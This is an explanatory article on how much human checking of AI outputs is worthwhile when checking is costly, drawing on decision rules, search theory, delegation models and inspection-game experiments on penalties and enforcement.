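# How much human checking of AI outputs to expect when checking is costly

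## What is the problem of costly checking?

Checking, or verification, is the work a person or system does to find out whether an output is correct before anyone uses it. It becomes a problem when outputs are usually right, because each check takes time but seldom finds an error. The people responsible for checking then have a reason to stop, and when they do, the remaining errors reach whoever relies on the work. Radiologists, code reviewers and content moderators faced this problem before chatbots existed, and AI systems have brought it into ordinary office work.

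*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who needs a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, a task that takes ninety minutes by hand. An AI system produces a draft almost at once. Suppose that such drafts are right 98 times in 100. The analyst can check the draft against the filings, or just read it through and send it if it seems fine. In Lijo's example, an analyst who checks finds two wrong figures, corrects them and finishes in 34 minutes, while a colleague who skips the check finishes in six. The colleague looks faster by 28 minutes, but Lijo argues that somebody will have to make up that time later, when the wrong figures come to light.

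### The basic rule

Whether a check is worth making depends on four quantities. The error rate, *q*, is the share of AI outputs that contain an error that matters before any checking; here it is 2%. The cost of a check, *k*, is the time or money one check takes. The catch probability, *d*, is the chance that a check finds an error when there is one. The loss, *L*, is the harm done if the error escapes. An error escapes when it gets past every check and the output is used, and the escape rate is the share of outputs with an escaped error.

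If the analyst sends the draft unchecked, the expected loss is *q* × *L*. If the analyst checks, the cost is *k* for certain, plus the loss from errors that the check misses, which comes to *q* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Subtracting one from the other gives the rule. Checking pays when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *k*

Dividing through by *d* × *L* gives a threshold for the error rate, *k* / (*d* × *L*), called the stopping rate. When the error rate is below this threshold, a check costs more than it saves.

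Suppose a check takes 30 minutes and finds 80% of errors, and an error that escapes takes 50 hours to fix. The stopping rate is then 1.25%. At an error rate of 2%, the analyst should check, though the gain is modest, since 30 minutes of checking saves an expected 48 minutes of repair. The table covers the same task for 1,000 drafts at several error rates.

| Error rate | Wrong drafts | Hours to check every draft | Hours of loss that checking prevents | Does checking pay? | Escaped errors if the analyst follows the rule | Total cost in hours |
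|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 500 | 4,000 | Yes | 20 | 1,500 |
| 2% | 20 | 500 | 800 | Yes | 4 | 700 |
| 1% | 10 | 500 | 400 | No | 10 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 500 | 40 | No | 1 | 50 |

When the AI's error rate falls from 2% to 1%, the analyst sensibly stops checking, and the number of escaped errors rises from four to ten. Total time lost still falls, from 700 hours to 500, so the number of escaped errors is a poor guide to whether things are going well.

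At any error rate, the stakes can change whether checking is worthwhile. At an error rate of 0.1%, the half-hour check would be worthwhile if a missed error did more harm than losing 625 hours, which is implausible for most briefs but quite plausible for a drug dose or a bridge.

The rule so far assumes that fixing an error takes no effort. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand, which takes effort and may fail. The gain from finding an error is then the value of turning a failure into a success, times the chance that the second attempt succeeds, minus the effort that attempt takes. A worker who cannot do the task well alone therefore gains little from finding the AI's errors.

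Checks also vary in thoroughness. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), which models chains of AI agents that pass work to one another, applies the rule to each increase in thoroughness. A more thorough check is worth having if its extra cost is less than the loss prevented by its extra chance of catching an error. The check in that model only removes errors that an agent inherits from the step before, so even a perfect check does little if most errors arise afterwards. Lijo lets the checker choose how long to look. In one worked case, where ten hours are lost for each escaped error, this gives a stopping rate of about 0.85%.

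### Error rates and checking costs in 2026

Error rates have been falling quickly. In September 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, on a test of knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave false answers as if they were fact half as much as its predecessor did. The start-up Oumi examined 4,326 searches for the New York Times to test Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the answers were correct 85% of the time with the model Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. But over the same upgrade, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not support rose from 37% to 56%. Google says the study has "serious holes". If the figures are roughly right, the error rate fell by two fifths while answers became harder to check, and a reader who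 has stopped clicking the links may be responding sensibly to both changes.

People are also handing more work to AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults use AI chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 44% of employed adults surveyed used AI for work, up from 32% in an earlier round, and 31% said their job required it.

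The cost of a check has no such general trend, because it depends so much on the task. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, says that a sudoku solution is cheap to verify, as is code that must pass a particular test, but that it is costly to verify whether code meets its full specification or whether an academic paper is good. According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, a tool that pulls set fields out of documents saves money even if a person reviews every output, since reviewing is much cheaper than extracting. In work that consists mostly of judgement, a reviewer has to think nearly as much as the person who decides, so the saving disappears. Frey, in *AI productivity growth will not match the computer revolution*, makes much the same division but also considers the harm errors do, saying that AI speeds up work where errors do little harm and outputs are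 easy to test.

Checking is difficult partly because it has no clear end point. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, quotes Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who contrasts checking with writing. A writer usually knows when a piece is done, but a checker cannot tell in advance whether there are errors or where they might be, and so has to guess when to stop.

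Checking time also limits how much work better AI can speed up. Lijo calculates this limit for GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, assuming an expert reviews every output. However accurate the drafts from GPT-5, a 2025 model, review time alone limits the speedup to 3.6 times at most. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, base a theory of the whole economy on this limit. They expect the cost of automating a task to keep falling as computing power grows, while the need for human time and experience keeps the cost of verifying the result high. The theory depends on people continuing to do the verification, but Cunningham expects AI to become good at that too, perhaps better than it is at writing.

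### Whose loss, and whose choice

Discussions of human oversight often confuse three questions: how much checking would be best for society, how much a person will choose to do, and how much will remain once everyone has adjusted to what others do. Applying the same rule to each question can give different answers because the numbers that go into it differ.

For society, *L* includes all the harm from an escaped error, whoever suffers it, but the analyst counts only the harm that comes back to them. If that is a tenth of the total, or five hours of the fifty, the analyst stops checking once the error rate falls below 12.5%, while checking remains worthwhile for society down to 1.25%. Between those rates, even an analyst who is neither lazy nor gullible gains by skipping checks that would benefit society overall. At an error rate of 2%, skipping them wastes 300 hours per 1,000 drafts.

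Huang and colleagues model the problem formally. In their illustrative settings, success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 units more to the institution, and the institution gives the worker's effort only three tenths of the weight the worker does. Workers who respond rationally to their own stakes hand too much to the AI and check too little, and the institution can end up worse off than before it had the AI. A small difference in how well a worker spots errors can change the worker's best choice from checking the AI's work to accepting it unread. Catalini and colleagues describe the same gap between firms and the public, in which a firm that deploys unverified AI agents keeps the gains while others bear much of the risk. *AI Debt* treats unchecked work as a debt that often falls on someone other than the borrower.

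An employer might try to close the gap by paying the analyst to check. This runs into moral hazard, which is slacking by a hired person whose effort the employer cannot observe. The employer sees a finished brief but cannot directly tell whether the analyst opened the filings. Inferring this from errors takes many briefs. Over 100 briefs at a 2% error rate, an analyst who checks nothing lets through two errors on average, compared with 0.4 for a diligent one. The analyst who checks nothing still has about a one in eight chance of letting through no errors at all. Fahn and Li argue that firms must find ways to make checking visible and reward it, at least where nobody can write down a formal test of the output.

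Free riding means relying on checks that other people do. Suppose the brief goes to five colleagues, each of whom would lose ten hours if an error went uncaught. A 30-minute check would save each of them less than ten minutes on average, so each has reason to leave it to the others. But the check would save the group 48 minutes in total, so the group would be better off if someone did it.

Free riding is also why scale matters. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) gives an estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, across more than 5 trillion searches a year. That total strengthens the case for having one party check on behalf of many readers. It does not by itself give any one reader a reason to check, because the effort of having every reader check grows in proportion to the number of errors.

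The discussion so far has treated the error rate as fixed, but in practice it may change. If the analyst stops checking drafts against the filings, complaints stop, and the team that maintains the drafting system has less reason to spend money on accuracy. Errors then become more common until checking is worthwhile again. An equilibrium is a state in which nobody gains by changing how much they check, or how carefully they produce, given what the others do. An equilibrium is not necessarily good, as with the five colleagues who each leave the brief to the others.

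Checks can hold down the error rate even when nobody is reacting to incentives. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* models a chain of agents in which each agent checks what it receives and then sometimes adds a new error. If agents add new errors 1% of the time and each check catches half of the inherited ones, about 2% of items are faulty in the long run under the model's formula. If each check catches only a tenth, the share is about 9%. The 2% rate therefore doesn't show that the checks are hardly needed, because the rate depends on them.

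### When too little checking is a failure

Finding an error can take more time than the error would waste. At an error rate of 0.1%, our analyst would spend 500 hours checking 1,000 drafts to catch one error that would waste 40 hours. Letting that error through is efficient non-checking. Non-checking is inefficient when checking would save more time than it takes, counting everyone's losses, as it would at an error rate of 2%. A "collapse" in human scrutiny should therefore mean that people check less than the total loss would justify. A decline in checking alone is not enough, because people should check less as error rates fall.

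Commentary on AI often skips this step. In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an opinion essay that credits chatbots as co-writers, Stein argues that the real danger is people who no longer check. Stein attributes much of this to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output despite contrary evidence that the person had or could easily have obtained. Stein also concedes that skipping the check is often an efficient response to the cost of checking. Each explanation can apply to different tasks, or to different people doing the same task, and an observer would see the same behavior in either case.

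Surveys of checking habits have the same limitation. In King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), 44% of UK workers who use AI said they usually or always check its output before using it, and 25% said they rarely or never do. Most had run into problems such as factual errors or missing context. For 58% the problems were a minor inconvenience at most, and 7% called them serious. The small share of serious problems suggests that many of the skipped checks were not worth making, although workers can only report the errors they noticed, and may not hear about harm to others. Lockey and Gillespie's *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (2025) reports that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. That figure includes anyone who did so once with a trivial email, as well as anyone who skipped the check on work like the A$440,000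 report that the consulting firm Deloitte Australia prepared for the federal government. Deloitte had to apologise for that report after AI-generated errors came to light.

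## How much would one person check if every error cost them in full?

Most people who check a draft decide how long to spend on it, as well as whether to check at all. An analyst can glance at the main figures for a minute or trace every number back to the filings. In October 2026, Lijo, an independent researcher, worked out how long the analyst would best spend checking an AI draft if they bore the whole cost of every error they missed. The calculation used mathematics that the US Navy had developed to hunt for submarines.

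### The best length of a check

If a draft contains an error, a checker needs *m* minutes on average to find it and *r* minutes to repair it. An error that isn't caught takes up *L* minutes later, where *L* is greater than *r*.

The model assumes that a checker is equally likely to find a remaining error in every minute of looking. The time needed to find it then follows an exponential distribution, and the catch probability after *t* minutes is

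*d*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*)

If *m* is five minutes, the checker finds 18% of errors in the first minute, 63% within five minutes and 95% within fifteen. The checker finds fewer errors in later minutes because fewer are left.

The expected time that a draft takes up is the checking time, plus repairs to the errors found, plus the loss from the errors missed:

*t* + *q* × *d*(*t*) × *r* + *q* × (1 − *d*(*t*)) × *L*

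Now consider one more minute of checking. After *t* minutes, a share *q* × e^(−*t*/*m*) of drafts still contain an error that the checker has not found. The next minute finds about one in *m* of those errors and saves *L* − *r* minutes each time. The checker should therefore carry on until the expected saving from another minute falls to one minute, which happens when

*q* × e^(−*t*/*m*) = *m* / (*L* − *r*)

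The right-hand side is the stopping rate for this model, *q0*. Below it, even the first minute of checking costs more than it saves. Above it, solving for *t* gives the best checking time, where ln is the natural logarithm:

*t* = *m* × ln(*q* / *q0*)

The left-hand side of the stopping condition is the escape rate, so a worker who checks for the best length of time lets errors through at the rate *q0*, however often the AI makes them. If it is best not to check at all, the escape rate is *q*. Either way, it is the smaller of *q* and *q0*.

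The exponential curve comes from search theory. *Search Theory* (Richardson, 1986) traces the field to work by Bernard Koopman and colleagues in the US Navy's Antisubmarine Warfare Operations Research Group during the Second World War. A ship that tries to search an area systematically still drifts off course and covers some of the same water twice. Its chance of having found the target therefore rises towards certainty without ever reaching it, as *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) explains.

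*The Theory of Search* (Koopman, 1957) shows how to divide a fixed amount of searching among places where the target might be. The best plan ignores places where the target is unlikely to be and searches the others until an undetected target is equally likely to be in each. Someone checking drafts from different AI systems faces much the same problem. They should skip the kinds of draft that rarely contain errors and check the rest until each kind has the same escape rate. Lijo's model covers only one kind of draft, and it puts a price on each minute of the checker's time instead of fixing the total.

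### What a better AI changes

The 0.85% stopping rate mentioned earlier comes from Lijo's main example. In that example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to put right if it escapes, so *q0* is 5 / (600 − 10). The table applies the formulas at four error rates. Its last column adds up the time spent on checking, on repairs, and later on errors that escaped.

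| Error rate | Best checking time per draft | Share of errors caught | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts | Expected total cost per draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 | 18.3 minutes |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 | 9.5 minutes |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 | 5.9 minutes |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 5 | 3.0 minutes |

The AI makes a tenth as many errors in the third row as in the first, but just as many reach the people who use the work. The worker takes the whole improvement as saved checking time. Those people start to see fewer errors only when the error rate drops below the stopping rate.

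Each tenfold fall in the error rate saves the same amount of checking, 2.3 × *m* or about 11.5 minutes here, as long as checking remains worthwhile. If each missed error lost the checker 100 hours, checking would remain worthwhile until the error rate fell to about 0.08%. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy would then save as much time as going from 90% to 99%, although it would raise a leaderboard score by only a tenth as much.

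While people are still checking, the escape rate falls only if checking becomes faster or the checker loses more from each error. Links to sources, automatic tests and displays of changes to a document all reduce *m*. Halving *m* to two and a half minutes halves the stopping rate, and escaped errors fall from 8.5 to 4.2 per 1,000 drafts. People may also check for longer, because checking has become more productive. At an error rate of 1%, the best check lengthens from 50 seconds to about two minutes.

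Whether easier checking also saves more time than a better AI depends on the AI's initial error rate. At 10%, halving *m* cuts the total time per draft to 11.4 minutes, while halving the error rate cuts it only to 14.4. At 2%, halving the error rate saves more, cutting the total to 5.9 minutes, compared with 6.6 from halving *m*.

The two can also move in opposite directions. Google's AI Overviews became more accurate in the tests described earlier, but their links supported a smaller share of the correct answers. If that makes errors slower to find, the model predicts that readers who still check will let more of them through.

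### Misjudging the AI's error rate

A worker has to choose how long to check based on a belief about the error rate, and that belief may be wrong. If the AI makes errors in 10% of drafts but the worker believes the figure is 1%, the worker checks for less than a minute when twelve would be best. Less checking and fewer repairs save about 12 minutes per draft. But errors escape in 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%, and the extra ones lose the worker an average of 46 minutes per draft. The worker is 33.5 minutes worse off per draft, but a record of working time would include only the 12 minutes saved.

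More generally, a worker who underestimates the error rate by a factor *f*, but still checks a little, loses *m* × (*f* − 1 − ln *f*) minutes per draft. The same formula applies when the worker overestimates the error rate, with *f* below one. In the example, a worker who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses 7 minutes per draft, compared with 33.5 minutes for underestimating it tenfold. Lijo concludes that it is better to trust an AI too little than too much.

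That advice is sound for an unreliable AI but not for one that is nearly reliable enough to use unchecked. If the true error rate is 2%, someone who believes it is 0.2% will skip the check and lose only the 2.5 minutes per draft that the best amount of checking would have saved. Someone who believes it is 20% will check for 16 minutes and lose 7. In this example, overestimating the error rate tenfold loses less time than underestimating it tenfold only when the true rate is above about 3%.

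Over-trust may explain the results of an experiment on management consultants, which Lijo re-examines. The researchers chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without the AI took 38 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Using the AI saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix. However, consultants who knew exactly how unreliable the AI was might also have checked very little, because a mistake in an experiment has little consequence for them. Lijo notes that the published data cannot separate the two explanations. Researchers could separate them by varying the stakes or by telling participants the error rate.

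### How many clean audits justify stopping

Before a worker stops checking, somebody has to estimate the AI's error rate by auditing drafts. If the error rate were exactly *q0*, the chance that *k* audits in a row would find no errors is (1 − *q0*)^*k*. In the example, this chance falls below 5% at 352 audits, so after that many audits with no errors, the worker can be 95% confident that the error rate is below *q0*, which is low enough to stop checking.

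The general figure is about 3 / *q0*, which comes from a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After *n* operations without the complication, where *n* is more than 30, its true risk could still be as high as 3 / *n*.

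An AI that is good enough to use unchecked can easily fail this test. In the example, an error rate of 0.5% is low enough, but an AI with that rate has only a 17% chance of producing 352 clean drafts in a row. Even at 0.1%, the chance is 70%. Thorough audits also take a long time. At the example's search speed, an auditor needs 23 minutes per draft to have a 99% chance of finding an error if there is one, so 352 audits would take 135 hours.

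Shorter checks can provide the same assurance if the auditor knows what share of errors they miss. The 4.3-minute check that is best at a 2% error rate catches 58% of errors. About 610 checks of that length that find no errors would be enough and would take only 44 hours. But an auditor who overestimates the share of errors caught will stop too soon.

There is also a case for requiring much less evidence. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that decisions should rest on everything known about a risk, and that a worst-case limit ignores much of that knowledge. In one example, a contrast agent used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a new agent has caused none in 167 patients. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, which would make it look much worse than the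 old one. If doctors first assume that the two agents are probably similar and then account for the 167 patients, their average estimate of the new agent's risk is about 0.02%.

A cautious estimate can make a danger look smaller. One author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% using the worst-case rate of false alarms and 5.3% using the paper's average estimate.

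The analyst should also use the average to decide whether to check, because the expected loss from an unchecked draft rises in proportion to the error rate. Suppose the analyst starts with an estimate of 2%, and is about as sure of it as if they had seen one error in 50 drafts. After 68 clean audits, the average estimate falls to the stopping rate of 0.85%, and the analyst can reasonably stop. A client or regulator who does not share the analyst's starting estimate may still want all 352 audits. Either count applies only to one kind of task, and the old audits could be poor evidence of how often a new version of the AI makes errors.

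### Where the results fail

The constant escape rate depends heavily on the shape of the detection curve. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) considered the exponential curve fairly realistic for many military searches but unsuitable for some others, and worked out a more general solution. Engler gives mineral and oil prospecting as examples of searches that the exponential curve does not fit.

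Checking a document may not fit either. Some errors are obvious and others are very hard to find, so the chance of finding one may fall as the check goes on. Lijo tests one curve on which this chance falls over time and another on which it rises. On both, the escape rate changes with the error rate. If the chance falls and the curve's time scale is five minutes, with repair and loss as before, the best check lets errors through in 2.4% of drafts at an error rate of 10%, 1.1% at an error rate of 2%, and 0.7% at an error rate of 1%. A better AI would then mean fewer escaped errors as well as less checking.

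Other checks consist of working through a fixed list. Suppose the analyst can compare every figure in a brief with the filings in ten minutes and is certain to catch any error by the end. Each minute of checking is as useful as the last, so the analyst should check everything or nothing, a pattern that AI reviewers in Lijo's experiment mostly followed. With the same repair time and loss, checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below 1.7%. If the AI's error rate fell from 2% to 1.5%, the analyst would stop checking and the escape rate would rise from zero to 1.5%, much as happened with the half-hour check described earlier.

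The model also assumes that the worker reads for the full planned time, even after finding an error. If the worker stops at the first error instead, long checks become cheaper when errors are common, because many of them end early. The worker therefore plans to look for longer, and the escape rate becomes

*q0* × (1 − *q*) / (1 − *q0*)

This comes to 0.60% when the AI's error rate is 30%, 0.77% at 10% and 0.84% at 2%, so slightly more errors get through when the AI is more accurate.

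The effect of over-trust is more robust. Lijo proves that workers who underestimate the error rate never check for longer than they should and never let fewer errors through, whatever the detection curve. Over-trust made the work faster and worse in 11 of the 12 comparisons using the two alternative curves, and changed nothing in the other.

All these versions assume that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs always work and that checkers raise no false alarms. Lijo predicts that escape rates stay level as the AI improves, but nobody has yet tested this on people.

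### Choosing whether to use the AI

So far the worker has always started from an AI draft. Huang and colleagues also let the worker do the task by hand, which changes how the worker responds to a better AI. The worker chooses how many tasks to delegate and how carefully to check the results. Two abilities matter here, which are how well the worker spots the AI's errors and how little effort the worker needs to do the task unaided.

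In their illustrative settings, the AI succeeds at 65% of tasks and the worker at 75%. A worker who notices an error redoes the task by hand, so with catch probability *d* the success rate for delegated tasks is

0.65 + 0.35 × *d* × 0.75

Delegating twice as many tasks doubles the worker's gain or loss, so the worker has no reason to delegate only some of them. The best choice is always to do everything by hand, delegate everything and check it, or delegate everything and accept it unread. The worker's two abilities determine which is best.

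Suppose a worker needs one unit of effort to do a task by hand. If the worker is poor at spotting errors, working by hand is best. This remains true as the worker's checking skill improves, until it reaches a threshold where the best choice jumps to delegating everything and checking with about three quarters of the maximum effort. At that threshold, the worker catches about 35% of the AI's errors. The success rate is 74%, slightly lower than by hand, but the saved effort makes up for the difference.

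The institution has more at stake than the worker and gives less weight to the effort saved. It therefore loses about 0.2 units per task when this worker starts delegating, even though better checking skill led to the change. If checking skill improves further, both the institution and the worker gain.

The loss is much larger when the worker accepts the AI's output unread. Suppose a worker who is poor at spotting errors needs 1.5 units of effort to do the task by hand. Delegating saves that effort, but the worker loses 1.4 units because the success rate falls by ten percentage points. The worker comes out 0.1 units ahead, and the institution loses 2.15. A slightly more efficient colleague, who needs 1.35 units to do the task, would keep working by hand.

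A more accurate AI can cause the same harm. In one example, a poor checker needs one unit of effort to do the task by hand, and does so when the AI succeeds 65% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, the worker does best by accepting its output unread. The success rate then falls from 75% to 70%, and the institution loses one unit per task. A worker who wrongly believes that the AI has improved also stops doing the task by hand, so over-trust can change who does the task as well as how carefully it is checked. In that case the success rate falls to 65%, and the institution loses 2.3 units.

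If a rational worker fully shared the institution's stakes, access to an AI could not harm the institution. The AI adds options without removing any, and the worker would delegate only when the institution also gained. The worker would still switch abruptly between the three ways of working, but only at points where the institution was equally well off either way.

Huang and colleagues find the same broad pattern when they vary the model. Mixing tasks of different difficulty blurs the boundaries between the three ways of working. A tight time limit makes matters worse, because some people no longer have time to work by hand and accept the AI's output unread. When the institution can observe checking, paying workers for it leads them to check more and reduces the harm. A larger reward for success has mixed effects, because the institution pays for it out of its own gain.

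They also show how to fit the model to real data, using one clinician reading chest X-rays. The clinician alone matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of 38 cases, the AI alone in 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI in 39.5%. From this they estimate that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors, and the fitted model implies that this clinician would do better without the AI. But the last two percentages correspond to 14 and 15 cases, so the estimate of checking skill depends on a single X-ray. They also excluded cases where the clinician had overruled a correct AI, because the model doesn't allow for that mistake. They present the exercise as an illustration of the method, not a test of the theory.

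## Where does checking settle when the quality of outputs depends on being checked?

The calculations so far used a fixed error rate for the AI, but producers may take less care when nobody is checking. Game theorists model this problem as the inspection game, in which one side chooses whether to be careful and the other chooses whether to check. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) compares the game to a penalty kick in football. The goalkeeper wants to dive the way the ball goes and the kicker wants to shoot the other way, so each is worse off being predictable.

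### The inspection game

Suppose a firm buys briefs from an outside supplier. The supplier saves *g* on each brief by being careless, but loses *F* if the firm finds an error. The firm pays *k* for each check and loses *L* if an error gets through. For simplicity, assume that careless briefs always contain an error, careful ones never do, and a check always finds the error. Let *g* be 2 dollars, *F* 20, *k* 5 and *L* 500.

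If the firm checks every brief, carelessness saves the supplier 2 dollars but costs it 20, so the supplier is always careful. The firm then finds nothing wrong and can save 5 dollars a brief by no longer checking. If the firm never checks, the supplier is always careless. The firm then loses 500 dollars on every brief and has good reason to start checking again.

The only equilibrium is a mixture, in which the supplier is sometimes careless and the firm sometimes checks. Each side will mix only if both of its options work out equally well. For the firm, the price of a check must equal the expected loss from skipping it, *q* × *L*. For the supplier, the saving from carelessness must equal the expected penalty, *c* × *F*, where *c* is the share of briefs that the firm checks. This gives

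*q* = *k* / *L* = 5 / 500 = 1%

*c* = *g* / *F* = 2 / 20 = 10%

This can happen without anyone choosing at random. The firm might have many suppliers, of whom one in a hundred is careless at any time.

When producers respond to checking, the error rate settles where a check is only just worth doing. For a check that finds every error, this is the 1% stopping rate from the earlier sections. In this equilibrium, 99 checks in 100 find nothing, but every brief would be wrong without checking.

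The firm spends an average of 50 cents a brief on checks and loses an average of 4.50 dollars a brief to the 0.9% of briefs whose errors escape. The total, 5 dollars a brief, is what it would pay to check everything. The errors that the checks catch save the firm only as much as the checks cost, so the whole benefit of checking comes from keeping the supplier mostly careful. Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, reach a similar result in a model where a speaker makes claims and a listener can pay to check them. The listener would not check if nobody lied. In the equilibrium that is best for the listener, the cost of checking equals the value of the information it yields, so the listener gains only because the threat of a check keeps some speakers honest.

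### The paradox of penalties

Doubling the penalty to 40 dollars would leave the error rate at 1%. If the firm kept checking 10% of briefs, the supplier would always be careful. But then the firm would have no reason to check, so it would cut back until carelessness was worthwhile again. In the new equilibrium it checks only 5% of briefs, so slightly more errors escape. The table shows how the equilibrium responds to this and other changes.

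| Change | Error rate | Share of briefs checked | Escaped errors per 1,000 briefs | Firm's cost per brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10% | 9 | 5.00 dollars |
| Penalty doubles | 1% | 5% | 9.5 | 5.00 dollars |
| Carelessness saves twice as much | 1% | 20% | 8 | 5.00 dollars |
| Price of a check halves | 0.5% | 10% | 4.5 | 2.50 dollars |
| Loss from an escaped error doubles | 0.5% | 10% | 4.5 | 5.00 dollars |

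The supplier's incentives determine how much the firm checks, and the firm's incentives determine how careful the supplier is. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument about crime and policing in 1989, and scholars have debated it since. Economists following Gary Becker had treated the chance of getting caught as fixed, which implied that longer sentences would deter criminals. In *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, Tsebelis (1990) argued that the police respond too, so under a wide range of conditions a heavier penalty leads to less enforcement and the same amount of crime. He argued that reducing crime requires changing the incentives of the police. By the same argument, a firm would get more careful work from its supplier by making checks cheaper or bearing more of the loss from errors.

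Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) show in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* that the paradox has limits even in theory. When both sides choose at the same time, it holds only if the choices are discrete, such as checking or not checking, and the change in payoffs is small enough. If the penalty were 1 dollar, for example, the supplier would gain from carelessness even if the firm checked every brief. Raising the penalty to 20 dollars would cut the error rate from 100% to 1%, but further increases would have no effect.

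The equilibrium error rate also depends on who receives the penalty. If the supplier pays it to the firm, the firm gains *L* + *F* by finding an error, and the error rate becomes *k* / (*L* + *F*). Doubling a 20-dollar penalty would still barely change the error rate, but a 500-dollar penalty would halve it.

Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, questioned whether the simple payoffs are realistic, rebuilt them using findings from empirical studies of criminal justice, and concluded that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all. Tsebelis's remedy is also disputed. According to Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Luciano Andreozzi's 2004 paper "Rewarding policemen increases crime..." shows that rewarding inspectors can change violation rates in counterintuitive ways.

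### What people do in the laboratory

Rauhut and Junker tested the paradox on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from one another, and each had an inspector who could pay 5 points to find out whether they had stolen. An inspector who caught a thief received 10 points. A thief gained 5 points and lost either 6 or 25 if caught. Everyone played 30 rounds in changing groups. Halfway through, the punishment rose in the first experiment and fell in the second.

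Theory predicts that people steal half the time under either punishment, and that inspections fall from 83% under the low punishment to 20% under the high one. The table compares these predictions with what people did. Its ranges cover the middle half of the rounds.

| | Predicted | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts, low punishment | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Thefts, high punishment | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
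| Inspections, low punishment | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspections, high punishment | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Inspectors checked less when the punishment was high, as Tsebelis would expect, but the drop was much smaller than the theory predicts. Thefts also fell. Rauhut and Junker reproduced this pattern in a simulation where roughly half of each decision was random noise. They conclude that punishment deters people because people are not fully rational.

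Other experiments also find that people respond to their own incentives more than theory predicts. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, gave inspectors larger rewards in a similar game with 200 participants. Thefts fell, as predicted, but inspections rose, although theory predicted no change. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, studied a version of the game in which theory does predict that fines deter violations, and found that they did.

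A firm that raises its penalties can therefore expect somewhat fewer errors and somewhat less checking. The size of each effect is hard to estimate from these experiments, because theft and inspection were both common and everyone learned after each round what their opponent had done. In the briefs example, the firm finds one error per 1,000 briefs, so both sides would have little to learn from. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) reports that people learned slowly even in the laboratory.

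### Committing to checks in advance

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also object that the paradox disappears when the policy-maker moves first. Suppose the firm announces that it will check just over 10% of briefs, chosen at random, and the supplier believes it. Carelessness would now cost the supplier slightly more than it saves, so the supplier is always careful. The firm's cost falls from 5 dollars a brief to about 50 cents, all of it spent on checks that find nothing. The supplier is no worse off, because it would have done equally well in the old equilibrium by always being careful.

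The firm checks about as often as before, but it saves money because the supplier no longer has to be careless occasionally for checking to be worthwhile. Doubling the penalty helps here too, because the firm then needs to check only slightly more than 5% of briefs and its cost falls to 25 cents.

But the promise is hard to keep. Once the supplier is always careful, each check costs 5 dollars and saves nothing, so the firm would like to announce the checks and then skip them. A supplier who expects this will ignore the announcement, and both sides will return to the old equilibrium. The firm needs a way to commit itself, such as a contract that lets the supplier see the audit records, or software that picks the briefs and withholds payment until someone has checked them. Agarwal and colleagues note that handing the monitoring to a separately paid supervisor can also restore commitment, although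 the supervisor may then collude with whoever they monitor.

The firm also has to know the supplier's incentives. If it announces a checking rate of 9% and sticks to it, the supplier is always careless and the firm loses about 455 dollars a brief. Announcing 20% costs only 1 dollar. A firm that is unsure what the supplier saves by cutting corners should therefore promise more checks than it thinks it needs.

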